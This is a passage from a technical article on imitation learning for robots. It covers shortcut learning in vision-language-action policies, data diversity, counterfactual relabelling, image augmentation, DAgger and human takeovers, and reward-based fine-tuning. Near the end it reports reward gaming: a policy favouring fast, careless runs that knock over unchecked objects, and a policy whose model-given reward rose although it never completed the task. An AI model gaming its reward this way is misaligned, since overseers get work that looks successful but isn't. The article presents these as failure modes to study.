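In another LIBERO experiment, the researchers gave each of the ten tasks its own camera viewpoint, increasing the number of viewpoints from two to ten. MiniVLA's success in new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

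With two viewpoints and five equally common tasks for each, a policy that sees only the viewpoint still has $\log_2 5\approx2.3$ bits of uncertainty about the task, which the instruction resolves. If each task has its own viewpoint, the viewpoint alone identifies the task, and the correlation given by the formula rises from 0.46 to 1. The extra viewpoints make the dataset more diverse by any simple count, but the policy no longer needs the instruction to determine the task.

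The same thing happens by accident in real datasets. In one Open X-Embodiment sub-dataset, from Berkeley, people moved behind the robot, so the background changed at about the same times as the task. In another, from Carnegie Mellon, the robot did different tasks in different places. In a third, Language Table, the lighting also changes, but the changes are unrelated to the task, so they don't create a shortcut.

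*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) also concludes that some kinds of variety can confound a policy, although it describes varied environments and objects as crucial.

Engineers don't have to record every combination to keep the factors separate. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, taught a robot to put a fork in a container while varying the fork, its position, the container, the table's height and the table's surface. With four values for each, there are $4^5=1{,}024$ combinations. They recorded only 16, using two patterns:

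- "L" changes one factor from the standard set-up, then changes it back before moving on to the next.
- "Stair" changes one factor at a time and keeps each change while moving on to the next.

The researchers trained the robot on 160 demonstrations from one kitchen, together with an existing robot dataset, then tested it in two new kitchens. It succeeded in 31 of 40 trials with Stair, 24 with L, and one when all 160 demonstrations used the standard set-up. Without the existing dataset, Stair's successes fell to zero and L's to 11. The robot also struggled with some new combinations of factors. With L, it succeeded in only two of nine new pairings of fork position and table height, both of which change the movement it has to make.

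A "diagonal" pattern changes every factor at once, similar to giving each task its own viewpoint. In simulation, it worked well when only two factors varied, so perfectly correlated factors don't always lead a robot to learn a shortcut. When five factors varied, only the Stair pattern did substantially better than choosing combinations at random.

### Counterfactual instructions for existing recordings

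*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to add alternatives to existing recordings from a wheeled robot.

1. Software splits each recording into simple moves, such as "turn left" or "go forward", based on the robot's path.
2. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes instructions that describe what the robot did.
3. At each point between two moves, the model proposes something else that the robot could have done there, such as "turn right at the orange table", along with the simple move that would begin it.
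4. A small policy, trained to carry out simple moves, produces the matching actions from the recorded image.
5. The new instruction and actions join the training data, paired with the original image.

The fourth step supplies an action to match each new instruction, which relabelling alone would not. The final policy is then trained on the same image paired with several instructions that call for different actions, so it can't predict the action well from the image alone.

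Glossop and colleagues express this as a lower limit on how much the instruction $\ell$ reveals about the action $a$, given the image $o$. With $m$ for the simple move,

$$I(a;\ell\mid o)\;\ge\;H(m\mid o)-H(m\mid \ell,o)$$

If an image comes with three equally likely moves and each instruction determines the move, the instruction can give at most $\log_2 3\approx1.6$ bits of information about the move. With only the original recording, it would give zero bits.

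Eleven people judged 440 of the generated labels and found about 60% of the descriptions and 70% of the alternatives correct. The model usually named real objects but often got the relation between the movement and the scene wrong, and some alternatives would have led to a collision.

They still improved navigation. Glossop and colleagues put the gain at 27%, but their results for the individual tasks add up to a larger one, from 23 to 68 successes in 135 trials.

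| Kind of instruction | Example | Without alternatives | With alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | "Move to the orange chair" | 7 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| Follow a structure | "Move along the white wall" | 2 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Move relative to something | "Move to the left of the chair" | 14 of 45 | 17 of 45 |

The CAST policy did not do better on every instruction. When told to pass a pillar on the left or right, it succeeded in two of ten trials, while the ordinary policy succeeded in all ten.

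The researchers also generated 500,000 alternatives for a robot arm. With other objects on the table, success rose from 19 to 35 of 60 trials. Without other objects, the scene suggested only one task, and success rose only from 32 to 35. This is what one would expect if the main benefit was attention to the instruction.

CAST generates new actions but not the images that would follow them, so the training data doesn't show where those actions lead. Glossop and colleagues suggest this may be why the robot often failed to return to its task after avoiding a person who walked in front of it.

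In *CounterAlign*, Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026) pair a recorded movement with an instruction from another recording and train a network to score such mismatched pairs low. The pairs serve as examples of what not to do, so the method doesn't need to generate actions. The score becomes part of a reward for further training on the existing data. Averaging their results over the four suites of LIBERO-PRO gives the following success rates.

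| Training | Objects moved | Different task requested |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, cloning only | 27% | 25% |
| Reward-based training without mismatched pairs | 38% | 31% |
| Full CounterAlign | 41% | 41% |

The mismatched pairs account for most of the gain when the request changes but little of it when objects move. This makes sense because swapping instructions teaches the policy about instructions. To learn to reach for the milk rather than the place where it used to be, the policy needs data in which the milk has moved, as in Chen and colleagues' Equivariant Counterfactual Training.

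Wang (2025), in *Generalization Capability for Imitation Learning*, argues on theoretical grounds for more varied actions given the same input. This differs from CAST because Wang's input includes the instruction, so the actions vary while the instruction stays the same. Recording two routes to the same shelf might help a policy generalise, but it wouldn't show which shelf the person wanted.

### More places or more recordings

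*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) provides the most thorough evidence on the value of variety, drawing on over 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 robot trials. People used hand-held grippers to record tasks such as pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its mat, in up to 32 places, with a different object in each. Researchers then tested the trained policies in eight new places with new objects.

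Scores rose with the number of places and objects, roughly following a power law. Extra demonstrations stopped helping after about 50 per pair of place and object, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs. With 32 pairs, success was between 85% and 92.5% on four tasks. Four people collected all the data for two of those tasks in one afternoon. But the curve fitted to the mouse task predicts that a score of 0.99 out of 1 would take 1,191 pairs.

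Each of these policies had only one task and received no instruction. The results therefore show that a skill can carry over to new kitchens, but they don't show that the robot has learned the right goal. A robot that always pours the water would get a perfect score even if its owner sometimes wanted the bottle left alone.

Engineers also need to vary whatever they want the robot to generalise across. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) varied scenes and objects separately in simulation, and found that each kind of variety helped most with new examples of that kind. Even with the better of two training methods, practising on one or four objects made the policy worse with unfamiliar objects than it had been before, while practising on eight made it better. For human video, *EgoVerse* (2026) found that varying the scenes improved performance most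 reliably.

### Editing the images

Image augmentation changes the images in a recording but keeps the actions. In the test with the two bags, Xing and colleagues used a generative model to show each recording from the other camera's viewpoint, which worked nearly as well as the third object. They also swapped objects. Software cut the target, such as a banana, out of each image, filled in the background, pasted a watermelon in its place and put the banana elsewhere as a distraction. The recorded movement now led to a watermelon in a scene where the robot had only ever fetched bananas. The swaps lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on a real arm, and from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation. Because the editing was crude, they measured only the shortcut score, not task success.

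Newer methods focus on making the edited images consistent. *InfiNoVA* (2026) builds a 3D model of the scene from several cameras and renders it from new angles. On four real tasks with random camera positions, its policies succeeded 5.4 times as often as policies trained without augmentation and 1.7 times as often as policies trained on all five physical cameras. An earlier method that generated the new views brought no gain.

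The amount of variety also matters. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), the success rate with changed camera angles rose from 27% to 43% as the number of training environments grew from 100 to 10,000.

Edited recordings can also replace some of the real ones. *Augmentron* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned π0.5 succeeded in 66.7% of trials in familiar scenes but 18.0% when unfamiliar objects were lying around. Replacing half of the real recordings with edited ones improved performance on every task, in both familiar and unfamiliar scenes.

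Keeping the action fixed while editing a recording assumes that the edited feature doesn't matter. If an engineer pastes the books onto the left shelf and leaves the arm's movement unchanged, the robot learns to ignore the books. That is a mistake if the owner wanted the emptier shelf rather than the left one, and the engineer can't tell from the original recordings which the owner wanted.

A simulator avoids part of this problem because the robot can carry out a new movement in the changed scene. *Real2Worlds2Real* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent to turn photographs or video into simulated scenes, vary their objects and layouts, and generate demonstrations in them. For the same amount of robot data, more varied scenes led to better generalisation. Someone still has to specify what counts as success in each scene.

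### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Question it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging demonstrations | A few new recordings of one task in every setting | Does the setting or the instruction choose the task? |
| More places and objects | New recordings in many places | Does the skill depend on this kitchen or this cup? |
| Viewpoint augmentation | Several cameras or a generative model | Does the camera's position matter? |
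| Object augmentation | Software to cut out objects and fill in backgrounds | Does the scene or the named object set the target? |
| CAST | A vision-language model and a policy for simple moves | Does the scene alone determine the action? |
| CounterAlign | Extra training on existing recordings | Does this movement fit this instruction? |
| Simulated variations | A simulator and a way to produce successful runs | Does the arm follow the object or return to its old place? |

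Bridging demonstrations look like the best first step for a robot that has learned one task per camera or per room. They need no generative model, and a person's choice of action in a real scene is better evidence of the goal than an edited image.

### Rival goals that nobody thought of

One objection is that engineers can't collect data to rule out wrong goals they haven't imagined. Few people would have guessed that the maze-playing agents described earlier were looking for high values in a single colour channel.

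But engineers don't need to list the rivals if they vary the scenes at random. Suppose that each of $M$ rival goals calls for a different action from the intended one in at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the homes where the robot will work. If people record in $n$ homes chosen at random, the chance that any of the rivals fits every recording is at most

$$M(1-\alpha)^n$$

For a single rival with $\alpha=0.05$, 59 homes bring this below 5%. For a million rivals, 328 homes are enough, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of $M$. Fifty recordings in one home count as one home if nothing relevant changes between them.

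This argument assumes that the demonstrator always acts on the intended goal and that the learner finds a goal that fits every recording. But training on an average loss can leave a policy with a rival goal that fails in only a few cases. The argument also doesn't rule out a rival goal that leads to the same behavior as the intended one in every sampled home. If every household recruits its own demonstrators and they all tidy up before filming, adding more homes won't show what the robot should do in a messy one.

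Xing and colleagues recommend fixing the factors that are hard to vary and systematically varying the ones that matter. A fixed factor can't become a misleading cue, but the policy may fail when that factor changes, as the cube-passing arm often did on a cleared table. Xing and colleagues also concede that their analysis doesn't identify which shortcuts a policy trained on Open X-Embodiment actually uses.

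Changing the training method can resolve some of the ambiguity in the data. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) argues that shaping a policy's internal representation can reduce shortcuts, and reports smaller drops in performance than comparable methods when the camera, lighting or background changed. Task scrubbing, described earlier, also works without anyone identifying the misleading cue, but neither method can determine which shelf the owner wanted.

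## Correcting a robot after it has been trained

An owner who sees the robot use the wrong shelf can show it the right one. Corrections like this have an advantage over further demonstrations because they come from situations the robot got itself into, so engineers don't have to guess in advance what will go wrong.

### DAgger

The standard algorithm for collecting corrections is DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. In its simplest form, it works like this:

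1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy control the robot, and save the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep whichever policy does best in validation.

The expert can also control the robot part of the time in early rounds, because a poor policy may mostly visit states that a better one would never reach.

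Ross and colleagues tried this on the racing game in which a cloned kart kept driving off the track. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 images. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. They also cloned an expert program that plays Super Mario Bros. The clone often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and so never showed what to do right beside it. DAgger's policies ran into the same obstacles in early rounds, but then learned from the expert's labels how to get free.

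### Why the loss grows linearly

DAgger replaces plain cloning's quadratic bound with the linear bound $uT\varepsilon$ mentioned earlier, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

The proof hands control from the expert to the policy one step at a time. Let $J_t$ be the expected cost when the policy $\hat\pi$ chooses the first $t$ actions and the expert $\pi^*$ chooses the rest. Then $J_0$ is the expert's cost, $J_T$ is the policy's, and

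$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J_t-J_{t-1}\big)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}u\,\varepsilon_t\;=\;uT\varepsilon$$

The runs behind $J_t$ and $J_{t-1}$ differ only in who chooses action $t$. The policy chose every earlier action in both runs, so it reached the current state itself. It disagrees with the expert there with probability $\varepsilon_t$, and a disagreement worsens the result by at most $u$ because the expert chooses every later action.

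Suppose $T=100$, $\varepsilon=0.01$, and the expert can always undo a mistake by losing three steps. The bound is then three lost steps, compared with 100 under the quadratic bound. The advantage disappears when even the expert can't recover, as when the robot drops a glass.

This bound needs a small $\varepsilon$ in the policy's own states, which change every time the policy does. To deal with that, Ross and colleagues write $\ell_i(\pi)$ for the error of policy $\pi$ in the states that the round-$i$ policy reached. Training on all the data so far means choosing the policy that would have done best in the past rounds. For suitable losses, this guarantees that

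$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)\;\le\;\min_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)+\gamma_N,\qquad \gamma_N\to0$$

The left side is the average error of each round's policy in the states it visited, so at least one policy did no worse than this average. The minimum on the right, $\varepsilon_N$, is the error of the best single policy on all the collected data. Therefore, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, some policy loses at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant.

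The theorem assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep networks generally don't have. $\varepsilon_N$ also stays large if the robot's observations aren't enough to predict the expert's actions, for instance because the expert can see something the cameras don't capture.

### Taking over instead of labelling

People are bad at labelling every state. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that people steer by feeling how a vehicle responds, but DAgger can leave them turning a wheel that has no effect. If control switches between the person and the policy, the vehicle seems to lag, and people may change how they steer.

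In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot, takes control when it enters a state that looks unsafe, and keeps control until it is back in a safe state. The method adds only the person's actions during these takeovers to the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that had to weave between parked vehicles. Every method started from the same cloned policy, trained on 10,000 labelled actions, and most rounds added 2,000 more. HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, as measured by how often the car left the road or hit something. DAgger became less stable in later rounds, when the person had less control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag made the labels worse.

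Takeovers depend on someone noticing that something is wrong. A driver will notice a car drifting towards the verge, but the owner of a household robot may not notice when it smoothly puts away a mug that someone is still using. A goal monitor might help by alerting the owner when to look. Some methods also treat the lack of a takeover as approval. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, the training target for any step without a takeover is the correction the robot was already making.

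### What a correction reveals about the goal

A correction shows the right action in one situation, but not the reason for it. Suppose a robot serves tea and leaves the mug at the edge of the table. Its owner takes control ten times and puts the mug in the middle, where there is a coaster. After retraining, the robot puts the mug there every time, and the owner has nothing left to correct. But the corrections don't show whether the owner wanted the mug in the middle of the table or on the coaster.

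Then someone moves the coaster to a corner. The robot puts the mug in the middle, and the owner takes over and moves it to the coaster. Suppose the owner puts the mug in the intended place 95% of the time, and the two goals were equally likely to begin with.

| Corrections | Probability if the goal is "middle" | Probability if the goal is "coaster" | Odds of "coaster" to "middle" |
|---|---|---|---|
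| Ten with the coaster in the middle | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 to 1 |
| One with the coaster in the corner | at most 0.05 | 0.95 | at least 19 to 1 |

The first ten corrections removed the error but didn't distinguish between the goals. Labelling every state, as in DAgger, wouldn't have distinguished between them either, because every label would have directed the arm towards the same spot. The eleventh correction is also evidence against a third goal, keeping the mug away from the edge.

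Informative corrections become rare as the robot improves. In Kelly and colleagues' final round, the car needed so little help that the person supplied fewer labels than planned. Someone therefore has to move the coaster on purpose to prompt one. De Haan and colleagues similarly searched over causal graphs by querying the expert in states where the candidate policies disagreed.

A robot may not learn the intended goal from a correction that would make it clear to a person, because one correction among eleven may hardly change the average loss. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* draws a quarter of each training batch from the latest takeover episode, which would give the eleventh correction more influence, at least until the next takeover.

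### Learning from successes and failures

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a Physical Intelligence model that learns from demonstrations, takeovers and its own attempts. After each attempt, people judge whether it succeeded, which determines the reward:

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{at the last step of a success}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

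where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. A second network, the value function $V$, learns to predict the total reward still to come. In a run that is going well, that is roughly minus the number of steps left. The advantage of a stretch of $N$ steps measures whether it went better than expected:

$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1}r_k+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

Suppose the robot folds a shirt for 50 steps, and the predicted time to finish falls from 500 steps to 420. The advantage is $-50-420+500=30$. If the robot drops the shirt instead and the prediction rises to 600, the advantage is $-150$.

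The policy then trains by imitation on all the data, with an added text input that reads "Advantage: positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold and "Advantage: negative" if it doesn't. When the robot runs, the input is always "Advantage: positive", so the policy can learn from failures without copying them. Corrections made by an expert who takes over the robot are always labeled positive, on the assumption that experts correct well.

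When making espresso or folding varied laundry, a version trained with practice data completed more than twice as many runs per hour as one fine-tuned on demonstrations alone, and failed about half as often. On the simpler task of folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without takeovers raised successes per hour by 50%. Each round of box assembly had 600 unaided attempts and 360 with takeovers. Successes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. The box results don't show how much the takeovers contributed. Amin and colleagues see takeovers mainly as a way to fix large mistakes, because operators can't intervene consistently enough to improve subtler things like speed.

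In one experiment that comes close to correcting a goal, the robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position that often led the earlier policy to fold it incorrectly. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human taking over, it succeeded 97% of the time. The robot had learned something from the judgments of its attempts that the demonstrations hadn't made clear enough. But the shirt and its starting position were always the same, so it may have learned a sequence of folds for that shirt rather than a rule about collars. Starting with the collar on the other side would help to show which it had learned.

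### Small corrections on top of a fixed policy

Retraining a large policy takes time, so *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* leaves the policy unchanged and trains a small network to adjust its actions. When an operator takes over, the operator's action $a_h$ moves the robot, while the policy still computes the action it would have taken, $a_b$. The small network learns to predict the difference, $a_h-a_b$.

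Giving this network $a_b$ as an input would create the copying shortcut described earlier. The proof takes three steps.

1. If the network outputs $\Delta$, its error is $\Delta-(a_h-a_b)$, which equals $(a_b+\Delta)-a_h$.
2. That is also the error of a policy $f=a_b+\Delta$ that predicts the operator's action from the same inputs.
3. Every $\Delta$ corresponds to exactly one $f$, because a network that sees $a_b$ can add or subtract it. The two learning problems therefore have matching solutions, however much data there is.

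So the small network can cancel the large policy's action by copying $a_b$ with its sign reversed, but it then has to learn the operator's whole action from scratch. The theorem alone doesn't imply that the robot must perform badly, because more takeovers could still improve what the network learns. In practice, though, a small network can't learn a whole task from a few takeovers.

The remedy is to hide $a_b$ from the small network and give it only the length of the policy's planned step. The network still receives the images and joint positions that the policy used to choose $a_b$, so it might be able to reconstruct $a_b$, but that is much harder than copying it. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the large policy succeeded 57.5% of the time alone and 95.0% with the small network. When the small network also received $a_b$, success fell to 40.0%, and the gripper often hovered over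 the target until time ran out.

A real robot had to insert three kinds of plug into a power strip. The table gives the number of successes in 30 trials.

| Method | Human work | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 5 hours of demonstrations | 3 |
| π0.5 retrained with HG-DAgger | 2 more hours | 6 |
| HIL-SERL, reinforcement learning with human help | 2 hours | 1 |
| π0.5 with online residual imitation | 2 more hours | 16 |

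This corrects a skill, since the difficulty was in lining up the plug, not in identifying where it belonged. The method also improved success on scene variations absent from its training, but only in simulation.

A similar approach works for a general model that controls a robot through text. After an operator takes over, the software adds the robot's positions at the start and end of the takeover to the model's next prompt. After two or three takeovers for the same failure, GPT-6 Astra largely stopped failing that way. A language model might work out why the operator stepped in, but the experiments measured only whether the model succeeded.

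### Separate signals for what to do and how to move

A robot attempting the wrong task needs a different correction from one whose arm keeps pulling to the left. In *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model watches the robot and sends these two kinds of correction separately. The model, normally Claude Opus 5.5, receives the user's request, recent camera images and a table comparing commanded with actual movements.

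If the task is wrong, it rewrites the instruction. The robot then runs its past commands in reverse with the gripper open to return to a familiar position, and starts the new task from there. This is similar to the remedy described earlier for instructions that change partway through a run.

If the movement is wrong, the model sends advice such as "push right, slightly". Policies can't normally follow such advice, so Zhang and colleagues trained the policy to do so with a version of DAgger in which the watching model, not a person, supplied the corrections. In half of the training samples, they changed the advice and the target movement to match. The correct movement in the same scene then depended on the advice, so the policy had to use it. With one-eighth of the full training data, this step raised success under a constant error from 47% to 82%.

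The table shows the full system's results in LIBERO.

| Problem | Without the watching model | With it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot received the wrong task | 0% | 96% |
| The user changed the task after three action chunks | 7% | 91% |
| The same constant error in every run | 9% | 87% |
| An error drawn at random for each run | 42% | 84% |
| No error | 96% | 89% |

The 0% in the first row is expected, because only the watching model had information about what the user wanted. This part of RoboThink corrects a wrong instruction, not a wrong goal that the policy learned in training. A policy that always fetches the ketchup in a certain scene would probably still fetch it after the instruction is rewritten. The last row shows a drawback, caused partly by false alarms.

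The tests of movement advice used tasks that the policy had already learned but that were left out of the advice training. The system also raised another policy's success from 0% to 25% under the constant error, in simulated kitchens that policy hadn't seen. All the experiments were run in simulation.

If the robot has the skill but picks the wrong object, a person can also point to the right one. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026) take a target from a click, direction keys or a vision-language model. As the network produces each action chunk, they add learned offsets inside it to shift the movement towards the target. On a real arm, this raised the average score from 32% to 79%. In simulation, where the researchers supplied the target's exact position, π0.5's success on held-out LIBERO tasks rose from 5.3% to 20.6%. The policy's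 weights don't change, so the robot needs a target again next time.

### Removing an unwanted habit

A robot trained on many people's demonstrations can learn several ways to do the same task, including some that its owner doesn't want. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Uncloning*, give the example of handing someone a knife blade-first. Their method, MoRE, edits the trained policy.

1. Label recordings by how the robot or demonstrator did the task, such as "handle first" or "blade first".
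2. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the policy's internal features or predicted actions.
3. Keep the classifier fixed, and fine-tune the policy so that the classifier predicts an acceptable label.
4. Discard the classifier.

Let $q_k$ be the classifier's probability for behaviour $k$, and $S$ the set of acceptable behaviours. The training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{wanted}}\big[L\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unwanted}}\Big[-\log\sum_{k\in S}q_k\Big]$$

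where $L$ is the ordinary imitation loss and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the edit. The second term uses only moments when the classifier gives the unwanted behaviour a probability below one half. Once the robot has committed to a way of doing the task, changing its movement is more likely to spoil the movement than to change the outcome.

Both terms are necessary. In a test where a four-legged robot had to take a particular route, the full method succeeded in 84.3% of runs. Without the second term, the robot always finished but took the right route only 49% of the time. Without the first term, it succeeded in 27% of runs. Across four simulated tasks, the full method raised the average success rate by 44 percentage points. Retraining the four-legged robot from scratch on acceptable demonstrations succeeded 100% of the time, but it requires the original data.

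On the real knife task, an edited π0.5 completed 15 of 20 handovers, 12 handle first and three blade first. Wang and colleagues caution that the method isn't a certified safety layer. The labels also don't include the reason blade first is wrong, so the robot might learn to turn knives round and still hand over scissors blades first. Trying it with scissors would be a simple test of how far the edit generalizes.

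### What a reward adds and what it brings back

Reward-based fine-tuning gives a robot feedback on outcomes, which cloning does not, so the robot can learn which movements lead to success and become faster than the people it copied.

But the reward can also leave the goal ambiguous. Suppose the coaster is in the middle of the table, and the judges mark a run as successful whenever the mug ends up on it. A robot that aims for the coaster then earns the same reward as one that aims for the middle of the table. The agent in CoinRun had a correct reward and still learned to run to the right.

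A reward also leaves out whatever the judges don't check. The reward in π∗0.6 ranks successful runs only by how quickly they finish. If the judges look at the folded shirt but not at the rest of the table, a run that knocks over a glass scores higher than a careful run that takes a second longer. A cloned robot might have avoided the glass because the demonstrators did. π∗0.6 limits this risk by imitating recorded actions instead of searching freely for reward, but its training can still favor faster, careless runs from the robot's own practice.

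Replacing the judges with a model reduces the human work but adds another source of error. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained on a nut-assembly task using only rewards from a vision-language model. The vision-language model often signaled success too early. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

### Effort, repairs and tests in new scenes

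| Method | What people do | Failure it mainly repairs | Tests in new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Label the states the robot reaches | Drift into unfamiliar states | Random Mario levels, but the same kart track |
| HG-DAgger | Watch and take over | Drift into unfamiliar states | Random obstacle layouts |
| π∗0.6 | Judge attempts, reset the scene and sometimes take over | Slow or unreliable skills, and results that judges reject | Over two hours of folding in a new home, with no success rate given |
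| Online residual imitation | Take over, for two hours in the plug task | Imprecise movements | Held-out variations, in simulation |
| RoboThink | State the request | Wrong instructions and steady movement errors | Unseen kitchens and altered scenes, in simulation |
| Target steering | Click or press keys, unless a model supplies the target | Going to the wrong object or place | Held-out tasks in simulation |
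| Behavior Uncloning | Label the ways of doing the task | An unwanted way of doing it | New starting positions |

The human work isn't directly comparable, because a takeover needs a skilled operator while almost anyone can judge whether a collar faces up. The collar experiment used 1,200 attempts of up to 200 seconds each, or up to 67 hours of robot time. If a robot always uses the wrong shelf, a few takeovers in scenes where the books have moved would be a sensible start. Recording them takes minutes, and which shelf the owner chooses is direct evidence of the goal they had in mind.
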